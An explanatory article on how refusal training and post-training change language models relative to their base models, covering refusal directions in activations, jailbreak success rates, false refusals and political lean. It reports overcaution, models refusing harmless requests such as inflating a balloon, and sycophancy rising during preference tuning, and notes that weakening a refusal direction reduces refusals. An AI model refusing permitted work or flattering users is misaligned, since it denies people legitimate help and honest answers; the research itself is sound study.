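# How refusal training changes what language models say, compared with their base models

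## What is the difference between a base model and a model trained to refuse?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers build one in two stages. First they pretrain it on an enormous collection of web pages, books and code, which yields a base model that has learned only to continue text. Then they train it further to act as an assistant, which includes answering questions, following instructions and declining some requests. This second stage is called post-training, and it produces the aligned model, which companies usually label "instruct" or "chat". Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline certain requests.

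A base model and a model trained to refuse can respond to the same prompt with very different text. A novelist, pollster or speechwriter may want what the base model would write but get the assistant's answer instead. To find out what changed, researchers give the same prompts to a base model and the aligned model made from it, which together are called a base-aligned pair.

### Predicting the next token

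During pretraining, the model receives the opening of a document and gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To produce text, the program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Pretraining rewards true or fair continuations only to the extent that they are likely to come next.

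To predict text well, a model has to learn more than word order. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue correctly only if it has learned long multiplication. Similarly, continuing a story about two colleagues who want the same job requires some representation of each one's goals. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, use the word "persona" for any character, real or fictional, that a model can simulate. On their account, a prompt is evidence about who is writing, and the base model continues in the voice of the most probable writer.

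*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) shows this difference in political text. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, before and after post-training. When a sentence began with what the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, promotes, the base model continued in the Foundation's own voice and wrote about free enterprise and limited government. When a sentence began with what the American Civil Liberties Union fights for, the base model wrote as "we". It also called Medicare for All a disaster for the American people and Donald Trump's presidency a disaster for the environment. The post-trained model continued the same openings with descriptions and numbered lists, and called abortion a complex and sensitive topic before giving arguments for and against. The two models gave much the same advice on how to cook a steak. These are single continuations, so they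 illustrate the behaviour but do not measure how often the base model takes which side.

A base model can also respond like an assistant if the prompt looks like a conversation with one. Marks and colleagues mention an early method that put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. Those conversations make helpful answers the most likely continuation without changing the model. A base model can produce a refusal in the same way.

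### The stages of post-training

Most companies publish little about how they turn a base model into one trained to refuse. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and intermediate versions are public for every stage of training.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts, pair each with a good answer and continue training the model on these pairs. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* that the model is still trained to predict the next token, but on different text. Much of that text comes from other aligned models. For the Instruct version of Olmo 3, the team replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from the newer GPT-4.1.

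Preference tuning comes next and uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer a judge would prefer, then adjust the language model until its answers score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves and, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) summarizes it, bypasses the reward model. A person doesn't have to choose the better answer. For many of its pairs, the Olmo team used a large model's answer as the better one and the answer of a very small model from the same family as the worse one, without anyone comparing the two.

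The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes an answer, a program checks it (for example, by testing code or comparing a number with the known solution), and training makes the answers that pass more likely. This stage of Olmo 3's training also includes chat prompts without checkable answers, and another language model scores the responses from 0 to 1.

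The figures below are for Olmo 3 Instruct, with the safety prompts added up from the data sets that Ettinger and colleagues list.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Prompts | Safety prompts among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | One example answer | 2,152,112 | 110,295 (5.1%) |
| DPO | A better and a worse answer | 259,922 | 26,671 (10.3%) |
| Reinforcement learning | A score from a checker or judge | 171,950 | No separate category |

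Other developers vary the order. Llama 3.1 went through several rounds of fine-tuning and DPO but, as Tam notes, no reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes commercial pipelines as rarely a single pass, because developers keep revising the preference data and safety policies.

### Where refusals and balanced answers come in

Training on refusals begins at the first stage. Olmo 3's safety prompts come from three collections that Lambert, Morrison and colleagues put together for an earlier recipe at the same institute, described in *Tülu 3* (2024). They include dangerous requests, some plain and some worded to evade safeguards, and harmless requests that teach the model not to refuse too much. One collection covers requests that call for something other than plain compliance even without any danger, because the question is incomplete, nobody could know the answer,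 or the question treats the model as a human being.

Lambert and colleagues also ran the fine-tuning stage without these collections. The average over six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills changed little. This is a rare measurement of refusal training by itself, or at least of the part that happens during fine-tuning. Since the model still scored 74.7 without any dedicated safety examples, much of the behaviour must come from somewhere else, perhaps from the base model or from the other example answers, many of which were written by aligned models.

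The later stages of that recipe had a smaller effect and lowered the score. The smallest Tülu 3 model scored 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 at the end. Fine-tuning doesn't always settle how a model refuses, though. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, went from 65.3 after DPO to 68.8 after reinforcement learning, and then to 83.6 when Ettinger and colleagues ran that stage about three times as long. None of the reinforcement learning data was included for safety, so a stage's purpose doesn't reliably predict what it will change.

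Neither recipe has a separate data set for balanced answers, which list several positions on a contested question and take none, but Anthropic says publicly that it trains for them. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reproduces some of the character traits that the company has used in training since early 2024. One trait is to discuss political issues "in an objective and balanced way", and another is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that come closer to these descriptions. Anthropic described the same method again in a 2026 update on its election safeguards.

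Models trained with the open recipes could learn to hedge on politics without anybody planning it. The example answers come largely from models that already do so. The chat prompts in Olmo 3's last stage are drawn partly from a collection that contains political debates, and a judge model may score answers to these higher when they present both sides. This is an inference from the recipe, and the effect has not been measured. The amount of political text involved is also small. Ceron and colleagues classified 2.6% of the Olmo 3 fine-tuning documents they sampled as leaning left or right, and 2.3% of the DPO documents, compared with 6.0% of the main pretraining data.

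### Refusal, deflection, balance and lean

People who call a model "censored" or "biased" may mean any of four things. Suppose someone asks for a speech in favour of rent control. A model that refuses says openly that it won't write the speech. A model that deflects gives a neutral history of housing law without mentioning that it hasn't written the speech. A balanced answer sets out the case for and against rent control. Political lean is harder to see because it is a consistent tilt across many answers, so no single answer can establish it. For example, a model might write a rousing speech for rent control and, when somebody else asks, a weak one against it.

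Anthropic's test sends a model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, each pair asking for the same kind of help from opposite sides. A grading model then gives the replies separate scores for even-handedness (whether both sides got help of the same quality), how often they acknowledge the opposing view, and how many are refusals.

| Model (November 2025) | Even-handedness | Opposing view acknowledged | Refusals |
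|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Even-handedness did not track the other two measures. Grok 4 and Llama 4 brought up opposing views about equally often, but only Grok 4 treated the two camps almost alike. Grok 4 also matched the Claude models on even-handedness while refusing almost nothing. All four models ran with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation, and Claude's includes an explicit instruction to be balanced. The figures therefore describe finished products, and how much of the result comes from post-training is unknown.

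The table has no column for deflection, and a reply that deflects can still count as even-handed in the first column. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a check in which GPT-5, acting as the grader, sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed although one was only neutral in tone and didn't engage with the request. GPT-5 and the original grader disagreed most about Llama 4.

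A model can also give balanced answers in one format and lean left in another. Many earlier studies found a left lean using forced-choice questions, which require a model to pick one of the given options. Tam let an aligned Llama complete sentences freely, and its answers were balanced throughout. She argues that the two findings are compatible, since a model that must agree or disagree cannot list perspectives.

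### How preference tuning shifts the odds

Why would a model that used to write advocacy start to write balanced answers? For preference tuning there is a formula. Lambert and colleagues give the goal that RLHF and DPO share. The training procedure looks for the model that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − beta × (distance from the reference model)

The reference model is the model before preference tuning. The distance between the new model and the reference model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers that the new model gives. Beta is a positive number that sets how strongly training penalizes this distance.

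The solution follows in two steps. At the optimum, the quantity "reward − beta × log(new probability / old probability)" must come out the same for every answer to a given prompt. If one answer had a higher value than another, shifting a little probability towards it would raise the total. Solving for the new probability gives

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / beta) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO rests on the same relation read backwards. It expresses the reward through the two probabilities, and Z cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, so no separate reward model is necessary.

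Beta controls how strongly training keeps the new model close to the old one. When beta is very large, exp(reward / beta) is close to 1 for every answer, so the probabilities hardly change, while a small beta turns modest differences in reward into huge differences in probability.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The reference is a base model, the prompt is a contested political question, and beta is 0.5.

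| Kind of answer | Base probability | Reward | exp(reward / beta) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy in favour | 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 8.3% |
| Advocacy against | 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 8.3% |
| Balanced answer | 0.08 | 2 | 54.6 | 4.37 | 80.7% |
| Refusal | 0.02 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.15 | 2.7% |

The balanced answer rises from 8% to about 81%, and each kind of advocacy falls from 45% to about 8%. The model has gained no new ability, since it could already write all four kinds of answer, and it still writes advocacy about one time in six. Training also rewarded refusals, but their share barely changed because the balanced answer received a larger reward. The balanced answer would reach only 38% if beta were 1 instead of 0.5, and more than 99% if beta were 0.25. Preference tuning can cause this kind of loss of variety.

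Under the same formula, a base model's lean toward one side can survive training, because two answers that earn equal rewards keep their original ratio. If the base model had favoured one side by 0.60 to 0.30, the balanced answer would still rise to 81%, and the two kinds of advocacy would end at about 11% and 6%, still two to one. Ordinary answers would mostly be balanced, but a forced-choice question that allowed only the two sides could bring back the original ratio.

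Real training departs from this formula in several ways. Preference tuning normally starts from the fine-tuned model, so beta keeps the result close to that model and only indirectly close to the base model. Training also stops short of the optimum, often on purpose. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, found that too much preference data made some skills worse. They also dropped the KL term in the reinforcement learning stage. The formula doesn't cover supervised fine-tuning, which can teach a model answers that the base model would almost never have given.

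### What a base-aligned comparison captures

Tam's two versions of Llama differ by everything Meta did after pretraining: several rounds of fine-tuning, a selection step that keeps only the best of several sampled answers, and DPO. The change from advocacy to balance is the combined effect of all this training, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of it refusal training caused. Most comparisons of base and aligned models have the same limit.

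Some study designs come closer to isolating the effects of specific training. Where developers release the model after each stage, researchers can see when a behaviour appears. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, across the training stages of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The rate more than doubled at the DPO stage and remained elevated through reinforcement learning. Researchers can also do the post-training themselves. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) trained three base models, using the same 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts for every training method it compared. The resulting models are cruder than commercial ones, but researchers know exactly what post-training they received.

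A base model may already have been trained on some refusals. Late in the pretraining of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues added instruction data to prepare the model for post-training. About 1.1% of the tokens in that phase came from the Tülu 3 fine-tuning set, where roughly one prompt in eight is a safety prompt. The Olmo 3 base model has therefore very probably been trained on many refusals, so using it as the baseline will tend to understate the effect of refusal training.

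## Do base models refuse, and what does refusal training add?

*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that base models also refuse harmful requests. Researchers had assumed that they didn't, since few people on the web turn down requests in the voice of a polite assistant. Earlier that year, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had described refusal as "a behavior developed exclusively during fine-tuning, rather than pre-training".

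Three base models and an aligned version of each received the same 100 harmful instructions. The base models were Qwen 1.5 0.5B from Alibaba, Gemma 2 9B from Google and LLaMA 1 7B from Meta. The figure at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The models always produced the most probable next token, so each model had only one answer per instruction. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry".

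| Average of three models | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 48% | 3% |
| Aligned | 90% | 3% |

The base models refused harmful requests sixteen times as often as harmless ones, so they already distinguished between the two. The figure for base models may be higher than 48%, because the program misses unusually worded refusals. The rise to 90% is the effect of all the post-training. Kissane and colleagues acknowledged that Qi and colleagues had already recorded refusals by two other base models.

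A base model needs some sign that an answer comes next, so the wording around each instruction mattered. The base Qwen worked with the format Alibaba uses for its chat model. In Google's format, the base Gemma mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense, so the researchers labelled the two speakers "user" and "assistant" instead. They used similar labels for LLaMA 1. The prompt for its aligned version, Vicuna, normally also includes a short description of a helpful and polite assistant. The researchers left this description out for the base model because it might have prompted refusals by itself, though every format still indicated that an assistant was about to speak.

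Refusal rates vary a lot between base models. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured rates of 48% for Llama 3 8B, 35% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 16% for Mistral 7B on a different set of harmful requests. A base model that doesn't refuse may not help either. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024), human raters found only about 5% of the base Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 805 ordinary instructions acceptable.

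### Why base models refuse

Text from ChatGPT can't fully explain why base models refuse. ChatGPT's answers, including its refusals, spread across the web soon after its release in November 2022, so base models pretrained later could have learned to refuse from them. But LLaMA 1 also refused about half of the harmful requests, and Meta collected its web pages before ChatGPT's release.

LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, however, while Vicuna's gave long moral explanations. When Kissane and colleagues pushed the base model towards refusing more, it often output claims that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out, which they called "incompetent refusals". Later base models may therefore have learned the style of a chatbot's refusal from ChatGPT text. But LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, which sometimes just repeated the instruction, and that could explain part of the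 difference.

In a follow-up test in the discussion below the post, Pythia 12B refused 13% of the harmful requests, far fewer than the other models did. Pythia was pretrained on the Pile, a public text collection from 2020, before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT's outputs are unlikely to explain these refusals.

Developers themselves also shape pretraining data. In the same discussion, the researcher Lawrence Chan noted that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. Alibaba had pretrained Qwen2, the successor to the Qwen that Kissane and colleagues tested, partly on instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. Filtering could indirectly encourage refusals if it removes pages where someone answers a harmful question, because pages where someone declines would then make up a larger share of the remaining data.

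Some developers put refusals into pretraining on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a data set of harmful web pages that a language model rewrote as dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested a related method, which adds reflections about safety to the pretraining text. Attacks succeeded 9.9% of the time on a base model trained on ordinary data, and 2.9% or 1.0% of the time on base models trained with two versions of the method. This is direct evidence that pretraining data can make a base model safer, although the test counted harmful completions, not refusals. *Beyond Safe Data* also reports that SafeLM, the model from the *Safety Pretraining* project, refused harmless requests. It turned down one about a trip to Japan on the grounds that a Shakespearean style was inappropriate, and it refused to design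 an advertisement for diapers.

Deliberate data choices can't easily explain LLaMA 1 or Pythia, though, and Chan said he didn't know why LLaMA 1 behaved as it did. The dialogue format is a more plausible explanation. If a prompt is evidence about who is speaking, as Marks and colleagues argue, then the label "assistant" suggests somebody who helps within limits. One commenter on the post remarked that a base model would probably portray a "henchman" as having fewer scruples. Pythia's results strongly support this explanation. Pythia's refusal rate rose from 13% to 100% when the prompt included Vicuna's description of a helpful and polite assistant, although many of these refusals were incompetent. The model and the requests were the same, and the description didn't mention refusing.

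Whether a base model refuses also depends on the first words of its reply. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) tested the base version of Olmo 3 7B on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones in similar language, such as a question about killing a Python process. When the researchers began the reply with "I'm sorry", the model refused safe and unsafe requests alike. With a one-word opening, first found because it improves the model's mathematics, the model refused selectively, much like the post-trained Olmo, and 0.2% of its replies to unsafe requests were harmful. When the same word had different punctuation and spacing, 42.4% were harmful.

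Wang and colleagues trace such effects to the training data. After "I'm sorry", the model's internal state became more similar to its state when reading refusals from its training data. For mathematics, they also replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token training set. When answers began with "Chicken", the resulting model solved 37.2% of a set of problems, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the original text. They ran no such experiment for refusals, so the evidence linking refusals to training data is only correlational. Such a link would be unsurprising in Olmo 3, whose base model has very probably seen many refusals in its late pretraining data.

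Base models probably refuse because of both the prompt format and their pretraining data. The format makes an assistant the likely speaker, and the data determine how assistants usually respond to harmful requests. This would explain why refusals appear in models that predate ChatGPT and why refusals in later models sound more like a chatbot's.

### How models represent refusal

If base models already refuse, post-training might strengthen an existing mechanism or build a new one. To find out which, researchers study activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes text. Arditi and colleagues subtracted the average activations for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones, which gave them an activation direction. When they added this direction to the activations of chat models, the models refused harmless instructions. Researchers can also weaken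 such a direction, which makes the model refuse less.

Kissane and colleagues took this direction from the aligned models and added it to the base models, which then refused more than 88% of harmful requests. This suggests that the direction already had meaning before post-training. In Qwen and Gemma, it also accounted for the refusals that the base models gave without any intervention, so post-training seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism. In LLaMA 1, adding the direction still produced refusals, but no single direction accounted for the ordinary ones, so post-training may have changed the mechanism more.

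The refusal direction transfers less well the other way, from base models to aligned ones. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested this on models including Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, which Kissane and colleagues had also used, and found that it had limited effect. Post-training may keep the base model's way of refusing but change the pattern that triggers it, which would explain both results.

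*Beyond Shallow Alignment* found a similar shift in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. The training methods it compared all moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, but to different places. The directions produced by plain fine-tuning and preference tuning were closer to each other than to the one produced by fine-tuning on answers that first reason about whether a request is safe.

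Yu and colleagues searched base models for "refusal circuits", small sets of neurons that can produce refusals without the rest. The circuits they found contained less than 1% of the candidate neurons, yet produced refusals to every harmful request in the test, while the remaining neurons produced none. They conclude that base models contain weak refusal circuits. However, the search may have partly assembled these circuits rather than found them, because it selected neurons by how well they reproduced example refusals. Independent searches of the same model also returned circuits that overlapped by only 26%, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that the model can produce refusals in several redundant ways.

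A single direction doesn't fully explain refusal in aligned models either. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, summarizes two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each produce refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

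Models also decline for reasons unrelated to danger. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared the refusal directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, questions with missing information and questions that treat the model as a human being. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, most pairs in Gemma 2 scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, for both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for more context.

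*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals made because the model lacks the knowledge with refusals made because the request is unsafe. Son and colleagues wrote 213 sets of closely matched questions and found that the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. A classifier trained to recognize safety refusals from the activations also classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases correctly. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals was right on only 58% to 63% of the safety cases, where guessing would give 50%. They propose that a model first commits to refusing and determines the reason only in its last layers. If so, training a model to refuse dangerous requests could also make it more likely to say that it doesn't know.

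In reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer, whether the model refuses can be determined later. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts to four such models. For each prompt, they generated five chains of thought and five answers from each chain. Answers to the same prompt varied much less when they followed the same chain, so the reasoning partly determined whether the model refused.

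The researchers then examined the prompts where the outcome depended most on the chain of thought. In a version of Llama trained on the outputs of another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined whether the model refused. For one prompt, one opening sentence led to a refusal in all 15 attempts, while another with almost the same meaning led to nearly full compliance. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policies, the outcome became fixed more gradually. In all four models, a single direction in the model's activations explained less about refusal than it does in models that answer immediately.

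### How refusal examples cause false refusals

To isolate the effect of refusal training, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained each of four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions with answers and 256 harmful requests with safe responses. A typical safe response consists of a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a reason. Kim and Kim varied only the safe responses, by moving or removing these parts.

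The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The harmless requests come from XSTest and only sound dangerous.

| Safe responses in training | Complied with harmful requests | Helped with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 2% | 39% |
| Stock refusal in the middle of the reason | 3% | 58% |
| Reason, then stock refusal | 2% | 60% |
| Stock refusal only | 3% | 48% |
| Reason only | 2% | 71% |
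| Reason that names the specific request | 4% | 80% |

Training on the usual format, which puts the stock refusal first, gave the worst results on harmless requests. After this training, Llama wouldn't explain how to blow up a balloon, while the model trained on reasons alone gave instructions. Leaving out the stock refusal slightly reduced safety. Compliance with a second set of harmful requests rose from 2% to 6%.

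Kim and Kim suggest that a fixed opening teaches the model to react to single words. In one experiment, they added the stock refusal only to responses whose request contained a chosen word, about 51 of the 256 responses. When the word was "shoot", the rate at which the model agreed to help with harmless questions about shooting (a photo, for instance) fell from 88% to 72%. The rate stayed at 88% to 90% when the word was "drug", "kill", "money" or "steal".

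An opening that isn't a refusal can also make the model less willing to help with harmless requests. When every safe response began with "Thank you for asking!", the model helped with 44% of them, compared with 71% without that sentence. Using 15 different wordings of the refusal brought the figure to 55%, which was better than a single wording but still worse than none. Much of the drop therefore comes from repetition. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that an apology at the start of a reply was enough to make the base Olmo refuse harmless requests.

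The training method matters as well. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* measured how often its three models refused the harmless XSTest requests before and after training.

| Harmless requests refused | Base model | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with reasoning | Preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

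Plain fine-tuning caused the most false refusals in every model. In one test, attacks on the base Gemma model succeeded 72.1% of the time. Fine-tuning with reasoning reduced this to 7.9% and hardly increased false refusals, while plain fine-tuning reduced it to 31.0% and caused far more false refusals. However, harder attacks in disguised wording succeeded only 3.4% of the time after preference tuning, compared with 38.6% after fine-tuning with reasoning.

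The two kinds of fine-tuning drew on the same requests, but preference tuning needs pairs of answers, so the researchers built a different set of 11,179 prompts for it. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the data. Even so, the number of false refusals a model gives depends heavily on what the refusal examples look like and how developers train on them, so making a model safe clearly doesn't require accepting a fixed number of false refusals. These refusals can get in the way of legitimate work such as malware analysis.

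### Effects on knowledge and general ability

Refusal training can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. Son and colleagues trained three models to decline questions that they couldn't answer and to decline unsafe requests, and varied the order. They began with models that already had post-training, so the experiment measures additional refusal training. These are their results for Llama 3 8B Instruct:

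| Training | Exam questions correct (MMLU) | School mathematics correct (GSM8K) | Trivia correct (TriviaQA) | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 62.9% | 65.5% | 63.1% | 26.4% |
| Knowledge refusals, then safety | 61.8% | 66.6% | 57.5% | 15.2% |
| Safety refusals, then knowledge | 46.6% | 35.3% | 42.2% | 74.8% |
| Both mixed together | 55.4% | 52.3% | 37.9% | 16.0% |

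Putting the knowledge stage before safety training left general ability almost intact, while the reverse order nearly halved the mathematics score. Qwen and Gemma also did better when safety came last, though Qwen's losses in the reverse order were smaller. Son and colleagues think safety training suppresses answers in general, and that the knowledge stage afterwards can't make the refusals selective again.

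A simpler possibility is that the order matters mostly because the last stage overrides the earlier ones. The safety data also contain harmless requests that sound dangerous, paired with helpful answers. Training on these last can undo false refusals from the knowledge stage. Knowledge training alone raised false refusals to 59.6% and lowered the mathematics score to 42.3%.

Some of the apparent loss of knowledge is also refusal. With safety first, Llama declined to answer half of the trivia questions, up from 17%, and its wrong answers fell from 20% to 8%. Whether a model still knows the answers it declines to give is a separate question, which also arises for political content.

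Comparing a refusing model with its base model would exaggerate how much refusal training harms general ability, because other fine-tuning also lowers it. An and colleagues trained the base Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary instructions without any refusals, and its average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 59.9 to 56.2. In Kim and Kim's experiments, where only the safe responses differed, Llama's averages stayed between 53.3 and 54.1. The format that caused the most false refusals did no extra harm to general ability.

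Developers may be able to avoid some of the side effects of safety training. Yu and colleagues trained only the neurons in the base model's refusal circuit. On average across three models and two training methods, the resulting models refused 58% fewer harmless requests than conventionally trained ones and kept 99.6% of their original capabilities. This fits their view that normal safety training changes many parameters that have little to do with refusing.

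### Training on responses alone

If a base model already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, it might need only examples of refusals to learn to refuse. An and colleagues tested this idea by fine-tuning base models on responses with the requests removed. On ordinary tasks, raters accepted 97% of the answers that a Llama model fine-tuned this way gave to new instructions.

For refusals, they mixed 500 examples into 1,000 ordinary responses and tested the models on unsafe requests from four collections.

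| Unsafe requests refused | Responses only, no refusals added | Responses only, 500 refusals | Requests and responses, 500 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 85% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24% | 72% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 41% | 69% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24% | 35% | 69% |

Llama and the larger Gemma learned to refuse most unsafe requests without seeing any examples of them, so they must have relied on distinctions learned in pretraining. The example refusals gave them some help, since each explained which safety rule applied, and a reader could often guess the request from the explanation. Mistral and the smaller Gemma gained much less. Mistral refused more after 100 refusal examples (60%) than after 500, so the individual figures are rather noisy.

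Llama refused 29% of the harmless XSTest requests when trained on responses alone, compared with 13% when trained on the matching requests as well. Refusal examples on their own can activate a tendency to refuse, but for Llama at least, including the requests helped the model learn which requests not to refuse.

### Beyond the existing tendency

Base models can refuse reliably without further training if the prompt guides them enough. Kim and Kim gave base models a prompt that described a safe assistant and contained five sample exchanges, two of them about safety. With this prompt, Llama 3.1 8B complied with only 4% to 6% of one set of harmful requests, about as few as a model trained to refuse. The samples also had the same side effects as training. Llama helped with 81% of the harmless XSTest requests when the safe responses in the samples gave only reasons, but with 52% when those responses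 began with a stock refusal.

Refusal training mostly adds consistency. A base model refuses when the format, the description of the speaker or the first words of the reply make a refusal likely, and small changes to any of these can change whether it refuses. Training makes refusal the normal response to harmful requests even when the prompt doesn't suggest it. Training also determines which requests the model declines, and the controlled experiments show that developers can easily set this boundary in the wrong place. At least in the larger models, most of the ability to recognize harmful requests exists before refusal training.

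All of this evidence comes from small open models, and nearly all of it concerns dangerous requests. Caution about politics may have a different origin. The base Llama in Tam's test readily wrote partisan text, but it was completing sentences and might have been more cautious in a dialogue.

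## Does a model's political lean come from pretraining or from post-training?

Both stages seem to contribute. Pretraining data contain more left-leaning than right-leaning text, and some base models lean weakly to the left. Post-training usually makes the lean stronger and more consistent. The size of each stage's contribution is harder to determine, mainly because base models answer survey questions unreliably. The studies either compare models before and after the whole of post-training or train them on chosen political data, so none isolates the effect of refusal training.

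### Base and aligned models on an election survey

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots and to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Most tests placed the chatbots left of centre. The base models scored near the centre, but so did randomly chosen answers. About 42% of the base models' responses contained no valid answer, compared with 11% for the chatbots. When Rozado checked the program that interpreted the responses, he agreed with it on 93% of a sample from the chatbots but only 56% of a sample from the base models. He called the base results inconclusive, because a lean acquired in pretraining might become visible only after fine-tuning has taught a model to answer questions.

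Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with newer models and policy questions from the 2022 and 2024 rounds of the Cooperative Election Study, which surveys about 60,000 US voters each round. They instructed the models to pretend to be a voter and answer "Support" or "Oppose".

The researchers put the answers on one scale using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of answers that spreads respondents out most widely. Opinions that usually go together get weights in the same direction, so a person's total works as a left-right score. On the 2022 questions, strong Democrats averaged −3.06 and strong Republicans about +4.2. The scale accounts for 32% of the variation in the answers, so it leaves out most of the differences between voters.

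The table shows how far each aligned model stood to the left of its base model.

| Base-aligned pair | Shift on 2022 questions | Shift on 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 points | 1.6 points |

Most of the base models scored within about a point of voters who identify with neither party. The aligned models clustered around −2.75 on the 2022 questions and between −1.84 and −2.66 on the 2024 ones, close to strong Democrats in both years. The base Llama was an exception in 2022 because it already scored −1.73, between weak and strong Democrats, so post-training added less to its lean than pretraining had.

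Each model answered every question ten times, and the researchers counted its most frequent answer. "Support" was listed first in five of the trials and "Oppose" in the other five, to guard against position bias, the tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list. The researchers excluded a fourth pair, Mistral Nemo, because its base model chose whichever option came first on every question. Averaged over both orders, its answers would have looked perfectly centrist even though they didn't depend on the policies. The other three base models gave the same answer in both orders more than 85% of the time.

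Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the lean is "introduced or substantially amplified by the alignment step" and doesn't come mainly from pretraining data.

### Political text in the training data

Ceron and colleagues used two language models to classify documents sampled from six training data sets as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every data set, by a factor of 1.66 to 6.29. The imbalance was greatest in the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, where about 86% of the political documents leaned left. The true imbalance may be larger, because in a test on news articles the classifier recognized 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

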